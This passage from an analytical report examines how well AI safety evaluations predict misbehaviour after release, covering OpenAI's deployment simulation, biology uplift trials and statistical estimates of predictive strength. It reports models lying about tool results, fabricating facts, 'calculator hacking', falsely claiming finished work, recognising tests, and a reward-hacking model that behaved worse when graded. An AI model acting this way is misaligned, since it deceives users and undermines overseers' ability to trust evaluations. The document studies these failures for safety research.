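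The ρ in these formulas has to be the correlation between the score and the harm itself. A developer is more likely to have an estimate of how well the score predicts behaviour. Suppose that correlation is 0.6, and that the correlation between behaviour and harm is 0.5. The two multiply to 0.3, as in the earlier example with 0.4 and 0.5. The reason is that, in standard units and with linear relationships,

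behaviour = 0.6 × score + other causes of behaviour

harm = 0.5 × behaviour + other causes of harm

Substituting the first equation into the second gives harm = 0.3 × score + other causes. The correlation between score and harm is 0.3 as long as those other causes are unrelated to the score. Adding another link with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.15.

If the developer forgot a link and put 0.6 into the threshold formula for a 1% risk, a score of z = −1 would appear to lower the risk to 0.013%. The correct figure under the same assumptions is 0.30%, more than 20 times higher.

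The multiplication depends on the score being related to harm only through behaviour, and release decisions can easily break that condition. A developer may add monitoring and restrict access when a model does badly on a test. Models with bad scores would then cause less harm than their behaviour suggests, and the correlation between score and harm would fall below 0.3 and could even turn negative. Correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 are compatible with any correlation between score and harm from about −0.39 to 0.99.

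Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk" and find little guidance on how to use them in a risk model. In one approach they describe, researchers choose a scenario, break it into steps and estimate how each step would go without AI. They then use benchmark scores as proxies for how much AI would change each step, and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole scenario. Researchers have applied this approach to nine cybersecurity risk models. It at least shows where each assumption enters, although the resulting number can look more precise than the guesses behind it.

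### From biology benchmarks to the laboratory

Biology is one of the few areas where researchers have measured several links in such a chain using models of about the same generation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting lab work with viruses, the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

The next link is whether people without that expertise can use it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, sometimes for as long as 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had comparable expert results. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not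 using all of the models' ability.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, a randomised trial of laboratory work by 153 people with little experience of it. Seventy-six could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, they all worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

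The primary measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is taken as 6.6%, that interval corresponds to success rates of about 1.6% to 17% with language models. A fourfold benefit, like the one in the computer tasks, therefore looks unlikely for the whole workflow, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling.

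The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded, so one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, also more than a doubling. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

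The models looked more helpful on finer measurements. Among people with language models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. When all five tasks were pooled, language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary result. Still, a modest benefit fits the evidence better than either no benefit or a fourfold one.

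Even a precise answer would have covered only part of the path to harm, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps as separate exercises. On the other hand, a determined person might learn to use language models better than participants did in four hours of training. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

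The result also comes from mid-2025 models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see where the DNA task had gone wrong. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right DNA fragments. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones. Only 29 people used the right fragments with the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41%. Choosing fragments is purely a computer task, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

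The trial can't supply a ρ for biology benchmarks, because it compared people with and without a set of models, and ρ describes whether models with higher scores help more. A benchmark could rank models perfectly by how much they help novices and still overstate how much any of them helps. Estimating ρ would take similar trials with several generations of models. According to METR (2026), this trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

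## How well do current evaluations predict behaviour after release?

OpenAI tests its models for everyday misbehaviour before release and can count how often they misbehave in real conversations afterwards. In 2026, OpenAI published comparisons of test scores with these counts for ChatGPT and for its coding agent, Codex.

For ChatGPT, forecasts of how often new models would misbehave, made by replaying real conversations, were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts from a conventional test made of difficult prompts were less accurate. But on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, replaying conversations did no better overall than assuming that each new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

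### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. Suppose GPT-5.1 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.2 will behave after release. OpenAI picks user messages at random from GPT-5.1's conversations and keeps each conversation up to and including that message. GPT-5.2 then writes the next response, and another language model checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. If that model flags 20 responses in 100,000 for one kind of misbehaviour, the forecast is that GPT-5.2 will show it at the same rate.

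After release, the same grader checks GPT-5.2's responses to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but if it misses some kind of deception in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real use too, and the forecast will still look accurate. Several categories also depend on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may do less openly.

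The simulation covers a single response, so it leaves out how users react to the new model and where the conversation goes next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample excludes business accounts, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software built on OpenAI's models, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

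Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses the previous model's rate for each misbehaviour as the prediction for the new model. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses this test for its system cards and launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Challenging Prompts results are available for nine of the disallowed-content categories.

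### What a correlation of 0.91 means here

Each simulation needs conversations from an earlier model, so the four releases allow three sets of forecasts, or 60 in all. On a log scale, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91.

Using this number as ρ would be a mistake, because ρ compares models with each other and most of the variation among the 60 rates is between kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts roughly 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any forecast that reflects such differences will correlate strongly with the outcomes.

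For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, a no-change forecast, which reuses GPT-5.2's rates, did about as well as simulation. The published figures give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulated rates and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

Predicting whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common is harder. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 27 changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

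Extremist content accounts for much of that difference. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so the test predicted no change three times, and Williams and colleagues counted each as an error. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16, though for large changes alone the simulation was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. The three predictions of no change were a failure of the test, since extremist content became about 18 times as common in GPT-5.1 and the test didn't detect it. But they reflect a lack of sensitivity in one category, and in the others the test predicted the direction of change better than the headline comparison suggests.

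Challenging Prompts was less good at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on all eight other categories, but in real use its rates fell in four of them. For violent wrongdoing, for example, the failure rate on the test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. The simulation correctly predicted that the real rate would fall.

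The test's failure rates also don't show how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.1 failed 15.9% of the hate prompts but produced hateful content in only 38 of every 100,000 real responses, a rate roughly 400 times lower. Such a gap is expected because the test prompts were chosen for causing trouble.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used Challenging Prompts results to forecast rates for GPT-5.4. For each category, they fitted a straight line on log scales to the test results and real rates of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and some forecasts were far off. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for seven of the 20 categories.

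| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulation | GPT-5.4, Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
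| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |

Non-violent wrongdoing means helping with crimes that involve no direct physical violence. The failure rate on those prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, which gave a forecast of 0.7 on the fitted line. A developer that relied on this test would have expected the problem almost to disappear, but the real rate hardly changed.

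The simulation's clearest success was predicting that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecast for fabricated facts was much too low, and the no-change forecast was closer.

The main test compared the simulation with the no-change forecast by the probability each assigned to the number of cases OpenAI later observed. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three.

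This scoring method gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so the result depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation would have done better than the alternative if fabricated facts had been left out, and much worse than it did if lying about tools had been left out. The result is therefore better evidence that the methods are hard to tell apart with 20 categories than that the simulation is useless.

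The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. That makes sense, because a no-change forecast has little error when the rate barely changes. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

### The worst miss

Calculator hacking is a form of cheating in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

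OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause of the large errors by having GPT-5.4 write new responses to its own users' conversations. Because these conversations came from the right release, any remaining error had to come from sampling noise or from the way OpenAI generated the responses. Most of the large errors remained. The researchers suspect that the software they used to run the model differed from the software behind ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the ChatGPT environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That's encouraging, but only forecasts for later releases can confirm it.

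Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the simulation can find problems nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated responses would have revealed it before release. They found this out in retrospect, however, and for one fairly common misbehaviour. (For GPT-5.4, the search was designed to catch new problems only above about 3 cases per 100,000.)

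Even a perfect simulation would leave some error, because the rate of misbehaviour changes during deployment. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Users' requests change, and OpenAI updates the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives its models. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

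### Forecasts that changed after the release

Researchers preregister a study by recording its predictions and methods before they see the results, so that they can't adjust either to fit what they find. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before releasing the model. After the release it made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

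The team then found two mistakes. One was in the calculation of the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and fixing it made that method more accurate. The other was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison, and Williams and colleagues report the results at every stage.

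| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after the team saw outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation was closer than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and the p-value for the final comparison was just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

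The first row matters most for a release decision, because only the March forecasts existed before the release. They didn't clearly beat either of the simpler methods. OpenAI's June summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered, without mentioning that the team revised them after the model was in use. The July paper uses the more careful term "outcome-blinded" for the revised forecasts.

### Forecasts from public conversations

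Outside testers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the publication of their chats.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last response in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Rates estimated from these responses were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Comparing two models by their WildChat rates identified the better one 63.9% of the time, which is what a correlation of a little over 0.4 would produce if scores and outcomes were jointly normal.

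*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models by adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Across all models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

They also ranked the five models on each kind of misbehaviour, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories. This is much closer in meaning to ρ than 0.91 is, because it compares models on the same misbehaviour. But each ranking contains only five models, all from the same developer.

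WildChat did worst on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use, such as misrepresenting completed work, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Such short conversations give a model little opportunity to go wrong partway through a long task.

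Outside testers usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a model had doubts that it didn't express.

### How often models recognise a test

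Replayed conversations also have the advantage that they don't look much like tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. For the other two measures, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the situation the model has been given.

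| Measure | Real ChatGPT conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of GPT-5.2 judges it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | at least 98.9% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 62% to 76% |

The first measure shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it noticed the test while working on the task. The second copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in real conversations came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

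Other researchers have also found that models are good at recognising tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers gave nine models from several developers, all released more than a year ago, 1,000 transcripts to classify as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models also tended to mistake real conversations for tests.

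Counts of how often models mention being tested in their reasoning may understate how often they recognise a test, because a model could recognise one without mentioning it. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that evaluations now provide much less information than before, though it's unclear how much less. If a model mentions being tested in 20% of cases, he asks how far anyone can trust the other 80%. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, considers it possible that its models are aware of tests more consistently than researchers believe.

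None of these rates measures how awareness changes a score. OpenAI's study of coding agents found that tests made the agents look less safe than they were in deployment. The common fear is the reverse, that a model will behave well when it knows someone is watching and so look safer in tests than it is.

### Coding agents that did worse in the test

Coding agents are much harder to simulate than chat. One session can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the results of the commands, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff.

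At first, a version of GPT-5.4 comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also use the original session, a copy of the code, past command results and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates also came close to its real ones. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no post-release rates to compare them with.

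*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) instead compares a fixed safety test with what agents did in real use. The test places an agent in a long task where it comes across something like a warning or a restriction and has to decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test to comparable moments in real use and found that all six models they measured made the right decision less often in the test.

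Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the study compared a test of whether agents respected warnings with real cases from de-identified Codex sessions. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen counts against the obvious explanation, that the models behaved worse because they recognised a test. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, raising success if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong.

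According to Infobae, models succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction presumably ignores it as a safety precaution. The difference could also arise because more capable models both guess better and behave better, but the experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation because it directly changed the test's stated purpose.

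*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a separate experiment at Anthropic in which a model also behaved worse under test conditions. Researchers trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack, but it would help if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Anthropic trained this model to behave badly, so the result is weak evidence of how often released models behave this way, but it does show that awareness of a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

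When comparing models, the variation in the gap matters more than its size. If all six agents had done exactly 20 points worse in the test, standardising the scores would have removed the gap. A gap that ranges from 10 to 37 points can put models in the wrong order. Suppose one agent respects 40% of warnings in the test and 77% in use, while another respects 60% and 70%. The second agent would score better in the test, although the first is safer in use. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose, so the test penalised some models more than others for misunderstanding it.

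The gap evidently didn't eliminate the ranking altogether, since models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the December 2026 post that reports this, gives no correlation. Six models are too few to measure one precisely, and the test cases were matched only approximately to real sessions. The study supports giving the test some weight when comparing models, but doesn't establish how much. OpenAI says it has begun to track the gap directly.

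### Evidence from outside OpenAI

No other developer or independent group appears to have published a similar comparison of scores before release with misbehaviour rates after it. The main obstacle is that only developers can see large numbers of real conversations with their models. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they compared test results, not behaviour in use. Anthropic described the science of alignment evaluations at the time as "new and far from mature", and noted that companies often publish such work late or not at all.

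Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies, although without data on real use. They had the models respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge which responses were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating long, artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. The two sets of results ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

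It's surprising that results from brief everyday chats agree so well with those from elaborate tests for deception. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safety that extends to serious situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts and excessive compliance. If the second is right, we can infer little from the agreement about the serious misbehaviour that Petri is meant to find.

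OpenAI's evidence has a similar limit, because it mostly concerns misbehaviour that is fairly frequent and, in a single conversation, fairly mild. Apart from exceptions such as sexual content involving minors, much of the data is about models that overstate their certainty, invent facts or falsely claim to have finished a task. A method that predicts these well might do badly at predicting an agent's attempt to escape its restrictions. OpenAI reports that its existing deployment evaluations missed unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The behaviour appeared during limited internal use, and OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what it saw.

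The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements for outside scrutiny with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. He thinks highly of the four groups but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and plans to publish a report on evaluations, internal deployment and whether researchers could detect a model working against them. It will examine how models respond to strong tests and whether they have attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

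## How is an evaluation's predictive strength estimated, and can more testing raise it?

The ρ × z rule requires a value for ρ, which developers don't normally publish with their test results. Few models have both a test score and a measured outcome, so any estimate has a wide margin of error.

### Comparing models, not kinds of misbehaviour

Estimating an evaluation's predictive strength requires a correlation across models for one kind of misbehaviour at a time, so the pooled correlation of 0.91 that Williams and colleagues report for deployment simulation can't be used.

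It's possible to work out roughly how much pooling inflates a correlation. Let B be the share of the variation in log rates that lies between kinds of misbehaviour, so that 1 − B is the share between models within a kind. If the forecasts vary in the same proportions and get the average for each kind right, then

pooled correlation = B + (1 − B) × correlation across models

B is about 0.82 across the study's four models for the nine kinds of disallowed content in OpenAI's conventional test, Challenging Prompts. A forecast with no information about how models differ would therefore still have a pooled correlation of 0.82, and one with a correlation of 0.5 across models would reach 0.91. The exact match with the published figure is partly luck, because that figure covers all 20 kinds. But reusing the previous model's rates, without any testing, gives a pooled correlation of 0.83 for these nine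 kinds, compared with 0.89 for simulation.

### An estimate from four ChatGPT models

Comparing changes from one model to the next removes the differences between kinds of misbehaviour. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for example, the failure rate on the hate prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, a factor of 7.6, while hateful content in real use fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 responses, a factor of 2.1. Nine kinds of content and three new releases give 27 such pairs of changes. Four of them include a test failure rate of zero, which has no logarithm, leaving 23.

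Across those 23 pairs, the log change in the test failure rate has a correlation of 0.59 with the log change in the real rate. The slope is 0.33, so a tenfold drop in the test failure rate went with roughly a halving of the real rate (10^0.33 is 2.1). Williams and colleagues do not report these figures, which were calculated here from their rounded rates. The same calculation with the simulated rates gives a correlation of 0.54.

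Neither number is stable:

| Pairs of changes included | Challenging Prompts | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 23 pairs without zeros | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| The same, without one influential pair | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| With extremist content added | 0.37 (26 pairs) | 0.60 (all 27 pairs) |

For Challenging Prompts, the influential pair is sexual content involving minors in GPT-5.1, which rose sharply both on the test and in use. The last row counts the test as predicting no change in extremist content, for which its failure rate was always zero. The pairs also aren't independent, because each involves two of the same four models and a single change in training could shift hate and harassment together.

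The ρ × z rule compares models by their levels, not by how much they changed from the last release. After subtracting each kind's average from the log rates, the correlation for Challenging Prompts is only 0.37. Comparing only neighbouring releases can miss a slow drift. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the hate prompts halved, from 11.7% to 5.7%, while the real rate more than tripled, from 11.4 to 39.0.

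A value between 0.3 and 0.6 is therefore a fair reading of this evidence, for one developer's test of everyday disallowed content.

### Turning accuracy into a correlation

Some studies report only how often a test picked the better of two models. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal, that share is arccos(−ρ)/π, as in Kennaway's calculation, and solving for ρ gives

ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − ½))

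For the 63.9% accuracy of the WildChat forecasts, this gives 0.42.

The conversion depends on how a study counts ties. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of 16 changes out of 27, which implies a correlation of 0.29. Leaving out the three ties for extremist content makes that 16 out of 24, which implies 0.50. For simulation, the implied correlation is 0.69 with the ties and 0.61 without them.

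Even with the ties settled, this method can disagree with a direct calculation of the correlation because the method ignores the size of a change. The simulation predicted that unsafe answers about self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, but they fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. This method counts that prediction as correct because the direction was right, but including it in the direct calculation lowers the correlation from 0.65 to 0.54.

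Ignoring size protects the estimate from a single extreme value but discards information. Near 50% accuracy, each percentage point corresponds to a difference of about 0.03 in correlation. If the 24 comparisons were independent, getting 16 right would be compatible with a true accuracy between 48% and 86%, and so with a ρ between just below zero and 0.90.

### How little a handful of models can show

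The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to Fisher's scale, artanh(r), where its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Suppose a developer finds r = 0.8 across six models. On Fisher's scale that is 1.10, with a standard error of 0.58. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.98.

With four models, the standard error of a correlation is 1 on Fisher's scale, so almost any correlation is possible by chance. Calculated separately for each kind of content, the correlation between Challenging Prompts and real use runs from −0.76 for violent wrongdoing to 0.97 for self-harm. Across the seven kinds with usable figures for all four models, the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.98 on Fisher's scale, and chance alone would produce about 1. The differences are therefore not evidence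 that the test predicts one kind better than another.

A correlation estimated from only a few models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentHarm and R-Judge, and found a correlation of −0.64 on seven models. This would suggest that models that are safer on one benchmark tend to be less safe on the other, but the 95% interval ran from about −0.94 to 0.22. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

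If the observed correlation were 0.3, the interval would exclude zero only with at least 44 models. A developer that released four models a year would need 11 years to collect that many, and both the test and the models would change in that time.

Similarity between models can also lower the correlation. Suppose ρ is 0.5 across all models on the market, but a developer studies only its own, whose scores vary half as much. If the two groups differ only in their range of scores, the correlation among the developer's models would be about 0.28, but the slope relating score to risk would be the same. A developer comparing its own releases may therefore do better to multiply the change in score by this slope than to use a ρ estimated from a different group of models.

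Estimating the slope also requires enough data. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each kind of content, log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β, using only three earlier models to estimate the two unknowns. Recalculating the lines gives values of α from −0.96 to 0.80. The lowest value is for sexual content, where the earlier models that failed fewer prompts happened to misbehave more in use. GPT-5.4 failed more of those prompts than GPT-5.2 had, so the line predicted that the real rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 110.2.

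A single slope for all kinds of content would have been steadier. The 16 usable changes before GPT-5.4 give a slope of 0.33, the same as the full set. The third column below raises the ratio of the two models' test failure rates to the power 0.33 and multiplies GPT-5.2's real rate by the result.

| GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses | Separate lines | One slope | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 18.6 | 24.7 | 39.0 |
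| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 27.7 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 106.0 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 57.9 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 3.6 | 11.4 |

The single slope comes closer in seven of the eight rows. Its median error is a factor of 1.1, compared with 1.7 for the separate lines and 1.3 for assuming no change. Nobody registered this forecast in advance, though, and a method chosen after seeing the outcomes will usually look good. Still, the result suggests that part of the conventional test's poor performance came from how the researchers converted its scores into rates.

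### Acting on an uncertain ρ

A developer that doesn't know ρ can still calculate an expected shift. The shift is proportional to ρ, so its expected value is the average ρ multiplied by z. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, a score of z = −1 lowers the estimate by 0.3 standard deviations, the same as if ρ were known to be 0.3.

The average should combine the data with what was plausible beforehand. Suppose the developer initially guesses a correlation of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on Fisher's scale, and then observes r = 0.8 across six models. Weighting the guess and the data by their precision gives a correlation of about 0.44. The surprisingly high correlation is adjusted toward the initial guess because it is a noisy measurement, just as a surprisingly good test score would be.

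Not knowing ρ does affect how much uncertainty remains. With the two values above, a score of z = −2 gives an expected outcome of either −0.1 or −1.1. This gap adds to the spread that remains even when ρ is known, raising the standard deviation of the outcome to 1.05, from 1 before the test. An excellent score on a test whose ρ is unknown can therefore lower the estimate of risk while making it less certain.

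Expected harm also falls by less when ρ is uncertain. In the earlier example where one standard deviation was a factor of ten, a score of z = −1 with ρ = 0.3 cut the mean rate by 61%. If ρ is 0.05 or 0.55 with equal probability, the cut is 49%, because the score barely lowers the mean rate when ρ is 0.05.

### More questions and more runs

Adding questions makes a score more reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if every model took a fresh version of the same test, and it limits the correlation that anyone can observe:

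observed ρ = true ρ × √reliability

Here true ρ is the correlation an infinitely long version of the test would have with the outcome. Suppose true ρ is 0.4, and models' true failure rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Prompts | Sampling noise (SD) | Reliability | Observed ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 points | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.82 | 0.36 |
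| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The first 800 extra prompts are well worth adding. The next 4,000 raise the evaluation's predictive strength by 0.03, and no number of prompts can raise it above 0.40, because the remaining error is proxy error.

Rerunning the same questions helps less than writing new ones. If a model fails a problem every time, running it again gives no information about problems the test left out. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured agreement between repeated runs on coding tests using the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when runs on the same problem nearly always agree. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, unlimited reruns at best multiply a score's standard error by the square root of the correlation, which cuts the error by 23%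 at 0.59 and by 3% at 0.95.

### The same questions in another format

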